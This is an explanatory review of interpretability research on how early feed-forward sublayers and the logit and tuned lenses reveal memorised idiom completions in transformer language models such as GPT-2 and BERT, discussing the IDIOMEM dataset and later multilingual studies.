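# Early feed-forward sublayers and memorised predictions in transformer language models

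## What is a feed-forward sublayer, and what is a memorised prediction?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a whole word or a fragment of a rarer one. Given "crying over spilt", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a model that has learned the English idiom gives "milk" the highest. The grammar and meaning of those three words don't make "milk" more likely than "water", so the model must have learned the completion from exposure to the phrase itself. Since 2022, several research groups have looked for the part of the network that such completions depend on. Much of their evidence concerns one component, the feed-forward sublayer, in the first few layers.

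### From "spilt" to "milk"

The model begins by looking up each token in a table of vectors, called the embedding. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers in this field commonly study, has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in each vector. If we assume for simplicity that each word is one token, the model then has three vectors, one per position, and it will predict the fourth word from the last of them. At this stage the vector at "spilt" contains no information about "crying", and it would be the same if the sentence were about spilt ink.

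Each layer changes these vectors in two steps. At the position of "spilt", the attention sublayer first computes how strongly to weight each position up to and including its own, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The vector at "spilt" can now contain information about "crying" and "over". The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately, using the same learned weights at every position. It can therefore respond to the whole phrase only if an attention sublayer has already brought in information about the other words.

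Both sublayers add their output to the existing vector and leave the old content in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the two steps like this, leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the one that leaves it. After all the layers, the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every sublayer's contribution. The running total is called the residual stream. Experimenters can easily delete one term from this sum, but the deletion also affects later terms, because every later sublayer computes its contribution from the altered total.

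After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "spilt" by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

### Inside the feed-forward sublayer

The sublayer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function f to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In small GPT-2 the intermediate step has 3,072 numbers, four times the width of the stream. Each of those numbers belongs to one neuron. If h now stands for the vector that enters the sublayer, and one ignores constant bias terms, the computation splits into a sum over neurons:

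FFN(h) = Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ, where mⱼ = f(h · kⱼ)

The vector kⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, and vⱼ holds its output weights. Both are fixed after training, so only the activation mⱼ varies with the text. It depends on how well the current vector lines up with kⱼ. Neuron j adds the product mⱼvⱼ, usually called a sub-update, to the residual stream. Small GPT-2 makes 3,072 sub-updates per layer at every position, or nearly 37,000 over its twelve layers.

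Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how one sub-update changes the probability of one word. Let e be the row of the output matrix for that word. Adding mⱼvⱼ to the stream multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by exp(mⱼ · (e · vⱼ)). If e · vⱼ is 2 for "milk" and 0 for "wine", and the neuron's activation mⱼ is 0.5, the odds of milk against wine rise by a factor of about 2.7. This is exact only if the output matrix acts on the stream at that point. After a neuron in layer 1 of 12 adds its sub-update, eleven more layers modify the stream before the output matrix acts on it.

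Newer models use slightly more complicated formulas. Llama 3 uses a gated design called SwiGLU, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a second projection of the input. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks. The gated design's output is still a sum of output vectors weighted by activations.

### Feed-forward sublayers as key-value memories

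The idea that these sublayers hold memories comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, they pointed out that the sum above nearly matches an older design, the neural memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a mixture of the associated values, weighted by how well each key matches. They proposed reading kⱼ as a key that detects a pattern in the text and vⱼ as a value that raises the scores of words likely to follow it. They also noted that feed-forward sublayers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for memories.

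They tested the keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles (layers counted from 1). They sampled ten neurons per layer and retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then searched the prefixes for repeated patterns and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Surface patterns like the first dominated layers 1 to 9, while topical patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards.

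The evidence for the values was weaker, especially in the early layers. The team converted each vⱼ into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest training example. In layers 1 to 10 the match rate was close to zero. From layer 11 it rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The team suggested that the lower layers do not share a vector space with the output, which would make ranking words by their value vectors meaningless there. That may be right, but the experiment that introduced the name still gave no direct support for what the name suggests, an early neuron that responds to "crying over spilt" and outputs "milk".

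A single neuron usually did not determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top word of the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron. When at least one neuron did have the same top word as its layer, 43% of the time the prefix was shorter than five tokens, which is about the length of an idiom fragment. The team therefore suggested that individual neurons might "cache" very common patterns.

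The 2022 paper made a looser claim about values, that a value vector more often raises the scores of a family of related words than the score of one specific successor. Annotators looked at the 30 top-ranked tokens for sampled value vectors in 12-layer GPT-2 and could assign 37% of those tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One vector ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. A neuron with this value vector might well raise the score of "milk" too, but it would do so after any text about beverages, so its contribution would not be specific to the idiom.

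Researchers still use the decomposition. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break a model's activity into simpler features. The two scored similarly on a standard set of interpretability measures, so the neurons are a reasonable unit of description. But the fact that humans can easily label a neuron is not evidence for or against its holding a phrase.

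### Memorised and general predictions

The idiom at the start comes from *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to distinguish two kinds of prediction. A general prediction follows from the context and knowledge of the language, so "crying over spilt" could continue with anything that spills, such as "wine", "water" or "juice". The memorised prediction is "milk" and nothing else. Predictions in ordinary text are mostly general. For example, "To get there fast, you can take this" could continue with "route", "train", "highway" or "advice", and memorisation can't identify one of them as the correct word.

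It is sometimes unclear whether a prediction is memorised. A model that completes "it's raining cats and" with "dogs" may have stored the saying, or it may have learned only that "cats" and "dogs" often appear together. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which predictions count as memorised, and they use two quite different ones.

One way to identify memorised predictions is to choose phrases with a single fixed completion that cannot be inferred from the meaning of the words, and to treat a correct answer as a sign of recall. Haviv and colleagues used this method to build their dataset of idioms. It needs no access to the training data, and it gives the same test items for every model. However, it does not check that a phrase was in the training text. It infers this because the model could hardly have completed the phrase correctly otherwise.

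The other rule compares the model's output with its training data. The researcher gives the model the opening of a passage it was trained on and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. A word-for-word continuation counts as verbatim memorisation. A common version of the test gives the model 32 tokens and requires the next 32 to match exactly. Unlike the idiom test, this ties the output to a known source. Haviv and colleagues object that the set of memorised passages differs between models, and even between training runs of the same model, which makes studies hard to compare. The exact-match test also counts some text as memorised that a model could produce without memory, such as a long run of consecutive numbers.

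An idiom that thousands of documents repeat is very different from a 64-token extract that might come from one web page, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

### Three ways of looking inside

The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as though the network stopped there. For "crying over spilt", it gives the rank and probability of "milk" after every layer, which shows when the word becomes readable. It cannot show that the model uses this information. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information that matters to later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token.

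The lens is least reliable in early layers, the ones at issue here. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found the lens's top-ranked words in early layers hard to trust. If "milk" ranks 3,000th after layer 2, the model may not have started processing the idiom, or it may already have identified it in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. Belrose and colleagues built a corrected version, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer. It reads the hidden states better, but it still shows only the information it can decode.

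In a knockout, the experimenter replaces a component's output with something uninformative and checks whether the model still predicts "milk". If it does not, the prediction depended on that component, at least under those conditions. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it has no special meaning in the network and can push the later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Those layers may then fail for reasons that have little to do with the idiom. The alternative is the component's average output over a collection of texts. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), averaging deletes the information that varies across the collection and preserves what is constant, such as generic grammar processing. A mean knockout is therefore less disruptive, and its result depends on which texts are averaged.

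Even a clean knockout can mislead in two ways. A component that every prediction depends on will look important for idioms too, so Barez and colleagues recommend measuring the damage to unrelated behaviours and comparing it with the damage from removing random components of the same size. An important component may also look dispensable because other components compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution.

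Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another input, rather than with a blank. The experimenter runs the model on "crying over spilt" and saves the output of, say, the feed-forward sublayer in layer 1. They then run the model on a similar prompt that does not call for "milk", perhaps "crying over cheap", with the saved output copied in. If "milk" becomes the top prediction, the saved output was sufficient to restore the completion in the new setting. Copying in the opposite direction, from "cheap" into "spilt", tests whether the original output was necessary. The two directions can give different answers about the same component. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses mechanisms that both of them use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and different ways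 of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions.

### Needed for recall, or the place of storage

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit, similar to the idiom case, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. In layer 0, the first layer, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In layer 1, a single feed-forward neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the model's score for "Prize".

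Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron makes the completion fail, so the test of necessity doesn't distinguish between them. Yet the head only copies the previous word forward, as it would for "ham sandwich", while the neuron's weights link these two words to "Prize". The test of sufficiency does better, since restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back. But it does better partly because the neuron comes last. Restoring a late component's output also restores the effects of everything before it, wherever the association is stored.

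A component can be necessary for recalling a text without being where the network stores it. Suppose that knocking out an early feed-forward sublayer stops the model from predicting "milk". The sublayer's weights may contain the link between the phrase and the word. Or the sublayer may turn raw embeddings into a form that all later layers require, while the link is stored in a later layer or spread over many layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads convey information about the sequence and feed-forward sublayers hold the memories, but a knockout alone cannot establish this for any given layer.

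## Why do idioms reveal recall?

Knocking out a sublayer can reveal something about memory only if the model was relying on memory for that prompt. Haviv and colleagues chose idioms to make this likely. In a paper released in October 2022 and published at the EACL conference in May 2023, they set two conditions on a piece of text rather than defining memorisation in general. They argue that if a text meets both, a correct completion is good evidence of recall. The conditions concern only the text, so researchers can apply them before running any model.

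### Two conditions on the text

The team splits each phrase into a prompt, which is every word but the last, and a target, which is the last word. The target must be the only correct continuation, whatever text surrounds the prompt. The prompt must also be irreducible, meaning that removing or changing any part of it allows other correct answers.

General predictions nearly always have plausible alternatives, because the text could go several ways and most meanings have several wordings. If a phrase has only one correct ending, general knowledge does not single out that ending. A model that predicts it has either learned the link between this prompt and this target or picked up a hint from the prompt. The second condition is meant to exclude hints, which leaves recall as the likely explanation.

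"Crying over spilt" meets both conditions, according to the team, because only "milk" completes the idiom and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" has much to do with milk. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition because "cats" alone hints at "dogs". "Break a" fails the first because it can continue with "window", "promise" or "heart" as well as "leg". A model that answers "window" has made no mistake, and we can't tell from that answer whether it knows the idiom. Most statements of fact also fail, because one fact can be worded in many ways.

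The "spilt milk" example is slightly weaker evidence of recalling the whole idiom than it appears. "Over spilt" is a rare pair of words, and many of its occurrences probably come from this idiom, so a model could learn to follow it with "milk" while ignoring "crying". That would still be memory, but of a shorter phrase. A model that had never seen the idiom in training might also guess "milk", since milk is one of the likelier things to spill. The team did not test this directly by training the same model on text without the idiom and checking whether it still produces "milk". However, correct completions received an average final probability above 0.6 in all the models they tested, which is high for a guess among several drinks and so gives indirect evidence of recall.

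The phrase "whatever text surrounds the prompt" also needs qualifying, because the team assumes natural contexts that nobody has designed to change the answer. Contexts designed to change it are easy to write. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes one by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu called Memo Trap. In this task, an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy" is followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct continuation is "heavy", but in most of the model families tested, larger models favoured "fonder" more strongly than smaller ones did.

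Newer models have a related weakness. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026), GPT-5.2 identified the meaning of 97% of figurative uses of idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian but only 35% of literal uses, though some of the literal answer options fitted their sentences poorly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) likewise found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved an altered version with a different answer. So the first condition is false if taken literally, but these failures support the idea behind it, that a familiar opening can trigger a stock continuation even where the context calls for something else.

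### How the team built IDIOMEM

To get enough test items, Haviv and colleagues combined three collections of idioms, MAGPIE, EPIE and the English part of LIdioms, with a list from the website of the language school Education First. From MAGPIE, the largest source, they took only idioms annotated with over 75% confidence and left out those that people often use literally. They then applied three automatic filters.

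The first removed every idiom of fewer than four words, because short prompts like "break a" tend to have many endings. "Crying over spilt milk" has four words, so it met this minimum.

The second filter removed idioms whose target a model could guess from a fragment of the prompt. The team gave fragments of one to four words from each prompt to four language models: GPT-2 medium, RoBERTa, T5 and ELECTRA. If at least three of the four predicted the target from some fragment, the team removed the idiom. This eliminated "go back to the drawing board", presumably because "drawing" already suggests "board".

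The third filter compared meanings using GloVe, a set of word vectors in which related words lie close together. It removed an idiom if the similarity between the target and any prompt word exceeded 0.75. It removed "boys will be boys" because the target repeats a word of the prompt. "Take it or leave it" failed both this filter and the previous one.

The filters removed 55.7% of the candidates and left 814 idioms, so the team started with about 1,840. The length rule removed 48.5%, the fragment test 6.1% and the similarity test 1.6%. None of the three directly counts alternative endings. The dataset includes "think outside the box", even though "think outside the" could continue with "norm" or "classroom" without sounding odd, whereas "make a mountain out of a" does seem to require "molehill".

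The team then ran four models on the 814 prompts. They counted an idiom as memorised by a model if the model's top prediction was the target word, or the word's first token if the tokeniser splits it.

| Model | Layers | Idioms completed | Share of the 814 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 364 | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 392 | 48.2% |
| BERT base | 12 | 230 | 28.3% |
| BERT large | 24 | 305 | 37.5% |

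BERT is a Google model that fills in missing words, whereas GPT-2 continues a text. The team therefore gave BERT each prompt followed by a marker for the missing word and a full stop. The full stop indicates that the phrase ends after one more word. GPT-2's input had no such cue, so the two families were not tested in quite the same way. Within each family, the larger model completed more idioms.

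### Memorised, correct and confident

The 814 idioms are the same for every model, but each model's answers determine which idioms count as memorised. On memorised idioms the model is right and usually confident, with an average final probability above 0.6, while on non-memorised idioms it is wrong and the average is about 0.2. Tracing the predicted word from layer to layer shows differences between the two groups. Recall could cause these differences, but confident, correct predictions could also look this way whatever their source.

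The team trained a simple statistical classifier to tell memorised from non-memorised idioms. Given only the language model's confidence, measured as the probability of the predicted word at the last layer, the classifier was right 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. Adding the probabilities from the earlier layers raised this only to between 78% and 85%. The two groups of idioms also differ in their wording. For BERT large, a classifier given only the token identities reached 72%.

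The team's second comparison group, short extracts from Wikipedia, has the same defect, because the models' predictions there also averaged a probability of about 0.2. A better control would use predictions that are correct and confident but not memorised. For example, "She unlocked the front door with her" strongly suggests "key", and a reader who had never seen the sentence could explain why.

The non-memorised group is also imperfect, as Haviv and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong answer does not prove that the model has no memory of the phrase. A model that ranks "milk" a close second counts as not knowing the idiom. Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, applied the same reasoning to proverbs in six languages and found that completions depended heavily on the form of the prompt. They therefore tried five forms, such as "Complete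 this proverb: no pain, no", and counted a proverb as memorised if any of them produced the correct ending. Haviv and colleagues argue that a few memorised idioms in the non-memorised group do no harm as long as the memorised group contains more of them. This is reasonable, since the mixing would normally make the groups look more alike than they are.

Finally, the test covers only one word. A model that supplies "milk" may be unable to produce the rest of the phrase from "crying". Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by hiding a random word of each proverb instead of the last one, for two families of models that can fill gaps. Larger models had still memorised more, and the differences between languages remained. *The Riddle Riddle* uses a stricter test, in which a model is given the first 40% of a riddle and must continue it word for word. This is closer to the 32-token verbatim test,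 which a model may fail even if it can supply an idiom's last word.

### Larger models and other languages

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) adapted the idiom test for models larger than GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 32 billion parameters, Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5. They collected 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, and filtered them much as Haviv's team had. Haviv's team kept an idiom in IDIOMEM if only one or two of the four filtering models could guess its ending from a fragment, even if one of those was GPT-2 medium, which the team went on to study. Kim's team avoided this by running the fragment test separately for each model under study. As a result, each model has its own list, with 2,114 English idioms for GPT-4o and 2,546 for Qwen2.5, instead of the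 fixed test set that Haviv's team wanted.

The scoring was also looser. For Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5, an idiom counted as memorised if the first token of the target was among the model's five likeliest. The team reached the other two models only through an online interface, so they asked each question five times and accepted one correct answer. These are the shares of idioms that passed:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Turkish |
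|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 80% | 56% | 93% | 37% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74% | 45% | 78% | 32% | 30% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 59% | 90% | 31% | 29% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 70% | 26% | 27% | 35% |

The contrast between languages is large and appears in every model, which fits the idea that models memorise phrases that occur often in their training data. The comparison between models is much less reliable. Kim and colleagues infer from GPT-4o's low scores that size may not help a model memorise idioms, but the smaller models had an easier test, because a target ranked fifth counts as a success for Aya-Expanse, while GPT-4o has to produce the target.

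Kim's team also tested whether models understand the idioms they can finish. Each question showed the complete idiom with five possible meanings, and the model had to choose correctly three times, with the options reordered each time. Models scored 3.8 to 15.8 percentage points higher on memorised idioms than on others, across all 24 combinations of model and language. This does not establish that memorising the words produces the understanding, because common idioms and explanations of them both appear more often in the training text, which would give the same correlation.

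Completing an idiom and identifying its meaning also do not always go together. Qwen2.5 chose the right meaning for only 54% of the Turkish idioms it could complete, while GPT-4o identified the meaning of 90% of the English idioms it had failed to complete. GPT-4o may have inferred some of these meanings from the words, since the models did better on idioms whose meanings they rated as easier to infer. But inference probably doesn't fully explain a figure as high as 90%. It is more likely that GPT-4o had already encountered many of these idioms and recognised them when given the full phrase. If so, the completion test misses much of what a model has memorised.

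Context weakens the connection further. Liu and colleagues asked models what a speaker in a short conversation meant by a proverb. Memorisation brought a gain of 12 points for one model in English but only 2 for another, and made almost no difference in Chinese. The conversation probably revealed much of the meaning. Context also helped in tests by Kim's team, where adding an example sentence to the questions raised Aya-Expanse's accuracy on Turkish idioms from 48% to 75%.

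Some researchers use "memorisation" to mean knowing what an idiom means. Almheiri and colleagues test this by asking for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, and report scores of 89% for GPT-5.2 and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across 18 languages. A model could reach those scores without being able to finish a single idiom, so they are weak evidence of the kind of recall that IDIOMEM tests.

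## How does a recalled word emerge from layer to layer?

To trace how a model arrives at "milk", Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and recorded the probability and rank of the word the model finally predicts, where rank 0 is the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary. They did this for idioms the model had completed correctly, idioms it had got wrong, and Wikipedia extracts with the same spread of lengths. For each of the four models, they averaged the results within each group to get a rank curve and a probability curve.

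When the model gets an idiom wrong, the curves track the wrong word it predicted. If a model ends "make a mountain out of a" with "rock", the curves show the rise of "rock" and nothing about "molehill". The comparison is therefore between right and wrong predictions, which are usually different words.

### The two phases

On memorised idioms, the predicted word first rises in the ranking while its probability barely changes. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers (counted from 1), the word's average rank improves until layer 20, while its average probability stays below 0.1. The team calls this phase candidate promotion. Once the word is at the top, its probability rises steeply until the last layer, where it averages more than 0.6 in all four models. The team calls this phase confidence boosting. In the other two groups, the word also reaches the top, but its probability ends at about 0.2 and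 the two phases are hard to distinguish.

Haviv and colleagues attribute candidate promotion to the "early layers", but in this model it continues to layer 20 of 36, past the halfway point.

Simple arithmetic explains some of the two-phase shape. Suppose that each layer raises the score of "milk" by the same amount, enough to multiply its odds against the rest of the vocabulary by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the probability goes from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91%. The curve looks flat and then shoots up, even though every layer contributes equally. Rank changes most in the early layers, because it can fall by thousands while the word is far down the list but cannot fall any further once the word is at the top. So any prediction that starts with a low probability and ends with a high one will tend to show a fall in rank followed by a rise in probability. Real layers need not contribute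 equally, and the phases may well reflect two different processes, but the shape of the curves is weak evidence for that.

### Where the climb begins

Memorised predictions start further down the ranking than non-memorised ones. Their average initial rank is about 6,000 compared with 3,000 in GPT-2 medium, and about 3,000 compared with 1,500 in GPT-2 large. Haviv and colleagues suggest that ordinary text often follows local patterns, such as common word pairs, which the early layers can detect from the last word or two. Completing an idiom requires the whole prompt. "Spilt" alone is weak evidence for "milk", so the model can't promote the word until attention sublayers have brought in the rest of the phrase.

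Another possibility is that idioms end in rarer words, which start at a lower rank whether or not the model has memorised anything. The team tested this by correlating each predicted word's rank at the first layer with its frequency in Wikipedia. The correlation was only about −0.2 in three of the models and +0.15 in BERT large, so they rejected the explanation.

However, this is weak evidence against it because the team used Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. Word frequencies and ranks are both heavily skewed, so the correlation could be weak even if common words nearly always start higher.

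The type of word may also affect when it emerges. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to trace final predictions through the layers of Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Idioms usually end in a noun, but a Wikipedia extract cut at an arbitrary point often continues with "the" or "of". The Wikipedia group's predictions could therefore emerge earlier for reasons unrelated to memory.

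The gap in starting ranks also looks smaller on a logarithmic scale, where ranks of 6,000 and 3,000 differ only by a factor of two. When Haviv and colleagues redrew their curves on this scale, the early differences shrank, especially in BERT, and the differences in the upper layers stood out more.

Individual idioms also vary widely around these averages. The team sorted GPT-2 medium's 364 memorised idioms into seven clusters according to their rank and probability curves. All seven showed the steep rise in probability, and none ended below 0.5. But one cluster, with 55% of the idioms, started near the top of the ranking, so the lens shows little climb in rank for about 200 idioms. The average starting rank of 6,000 comes mainly from the other 45%, whose own average could be as high as 13,000.

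### What the earlier layers add

The classifiers that Haviv and colleagues trained to separate memorised from non-memorised idioms give a more direct test. If the route to the answer is distinctive, a classifier that has the probabilities from every layer should clearly beat one that has only the final probability. These are their accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Ranks, all layers | Final probability only | Probabilities, all layers | Gain over final probability |
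|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 63.2% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 5.1 points |
| GPT-2 large | 59.5% | 83.3% | 84.0% | 0.7 points |
| BERT base | 73.3% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 6.5 points |
| BERT large | 64.5% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 3.4 points |

The gain for GPT-2 large is well within the variation between test splits, which was about 2.3 points for each classifier. The gains for GPT-2 medium and BERT base are larger, so the route seems to carry some extra information in those models. That information may not come from the early layers, though, because "all layers" includes the ones just before the last.

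Ranks define candidate promotion, but they separate the groups poorly. Adding them to the probabilities lowered accuracy slightly in every model. Most of the separation comes from final confidence. The classifier results therefore show that the groups differ, but they provide little evidence that the difference lies in the early rise in rank.

### The late rise in newer models

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) studied 20 models from six families: Pythia, StarCoder, OpenLLaMA and three generations of OLMo. All but two have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used the 32-token verbatim test instead of idioms, and counted a sequence as unmemorised if the model matched none of the 32 tokens.

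With the logit lens, token probabilities rose slowly in the early layers and sharply in the later ones for both kinds of text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the late rise is mainly a general feature of how models produce output. The rise alone is therefore not a sign of memorisation. However, memorised tokens reached higher probabilities in the later layers and became highly predictable well before the last one.

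Short prompts are a likely reason the comparison groups in the idiom study showed so little of it. Many words could follow the first four words of a Wikipedia sentence, while 32 tokens often narrow the options considerably.

Candidate promotion is the only remaining phase that might be distinctive. Chen and colleagues did not track ranks, so their lens results do not test it directly. Their evidence about early layers comes from an experiment that added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer and compared the activity in later layers with that of a run without added noise. The noise ranged from 10% to 50% of the stream's typical magnitude.

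In all the families, the later layers partly undid the damage, and their activity moved back toward that of the clean run. Both attention and feed-forward sublayers recovered less fully for memorised text. The team therefore proposes a two-stage hypothesis, in which early layers set up the features needed for exact recall and later layers turn them into output probabilities.

This fits Haviv and colleagues' account, but the noise always entered at the first layer. Without a test where noise enters halfway up, we can't tell whether memorised text depends especially on early layers or is fragile to noise at any layer. The effect also varied between models. In OLMo1-7B, code and other structured text made up 50% of memorised sequences without noise and 91% under the strongest noise, so the model lost its memorised prose first. In OLMo3-32B, the share stayed at about 44%.

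The team also removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, by replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They then measured how much of the memorised continuation changed. Removing a head from layer 0, the first layer, changed about 15% of the tokens in OLMo1-1B and about 5% in the 7B version.

First layers generally scored high in every model family, but the pattern across later layers differed. In Pythia-12B, the heads that mattered across many kinds of text became steadily rarer after the early-middle layers, while OLMo2-13B had another group of these heads in the middle and later layers. Models from the same family had similar patterns, which suggests that training influences where these heads are located. Between 0% and 4.7% of heads mattered for every kind of text, depending on the model.

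These removals used only memorised sequences, so they do not distinguish heads used for recall from heads used for prediction in general. The distinction matters most for the first layer. When Belrose and colleagues deleted layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time, only the first proved essential for predicting ordinary text.

The lens and noise results suggest that the early phase is more likely than the late rise to be specific to memory, since the late rise also occurs with unmemorised text. The noise experiment supports this more strongly than the rank curves do.

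### Can the lens be trusted in early layers?

The rank curves also depend on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers, partly because it leaves out everything that later layers add to the residual stream. If later layers regularly shift the stream in the same direction whatever the text, the lens leaves out that shift and its ranking is wrong.

Belrose and colleagues measured how much the lens's average prediction differed from the model's own average output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input word in more than half of the layers. For "crying over spilt", for example, the top word would be "spilt".

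The lens is less certain to work on BERT than on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues note that it suits networks that normalise the residual stream before each sublayer, as GPT-2 does, whereas BERT normalises it afterwards.

The tuned lens corrects for some of this with its separate translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This can considerably change the layer at which a word seems to emerge. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the raw lens decoded middle layers with 5% to 8% accuracy, compared with 30% to 36% for a learned lens. The mechanism behind one completion, which links "best" to "worst", appeared only at layers 9 to 11 with the raw lens and six layers earlier with the learned one.

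Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia-12B on a memorised text, the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and found that the tuned lens showed very confident predictions at early layers after "It was the best of times". This is a single passage, but it does not fit a profile in which confidence rises only in late layers. Haviv and colleagues used the raw lens, so layer 20 in GPT-2 large may be where that lens can first decode "milk" rather than where the model's prediction is fixed. Using the tuned lens could place recall earlier, which would help their case.

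Relying on the raw lens could also weaken the explanation of the starting ranks. With the tuned lens, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the ten most common tokens supplied more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B. Later layers replaced about 80% of those predictions. With the raw lens, rarer tokens dominated the early layers instead. If the raw lens distorts the influence of frequency that badly in GPT-2 as well, we can learn little from the weak correlation between frequency and starting rank.

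With the tuned lens, an apparent early guess by the model could be the lens's default output. If an early vector contains no useful information about the next word, the best that training can do is make the lens reproduce the model's average output, in which common words rank highest. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked for a related bias by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, which suggests that its frequency in the lens's training data does not fully explain the pattern.

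Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out early layers. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its lens analysis to the last ten layers. This approach can't be used to test claims about early recall, because those claims are about the layers it leaves out.

### Checking the lens by intervention

Interventions offer a way round the difficulty, because the experimenter reads the result from the model's actual output and needs no lens.

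*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used activation patching to check the timing suggested by its tuned lens, which indicated that models first gather the permitted answers to a question and only later choose between them. The team took the hidden state from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after a copy in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy in a later layer. This switch happened close to where the lens had placed it in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but earlier than the lens had indicated in Llama 3 8B.

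Similar evidence comes from GPT-2 medium, one of the models in the idiom study. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked it for the capital of Poland and applied the raw lens. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 (the model has 24 layers, counted from 0). They then inserted the feed-forward output from layer 19 into runs on unrelated strings of words, each ending where the model was about to repeat a country's name. That country's capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average and came first in 21% of cases, so the change seen through the lens reflected a real step in the computation.

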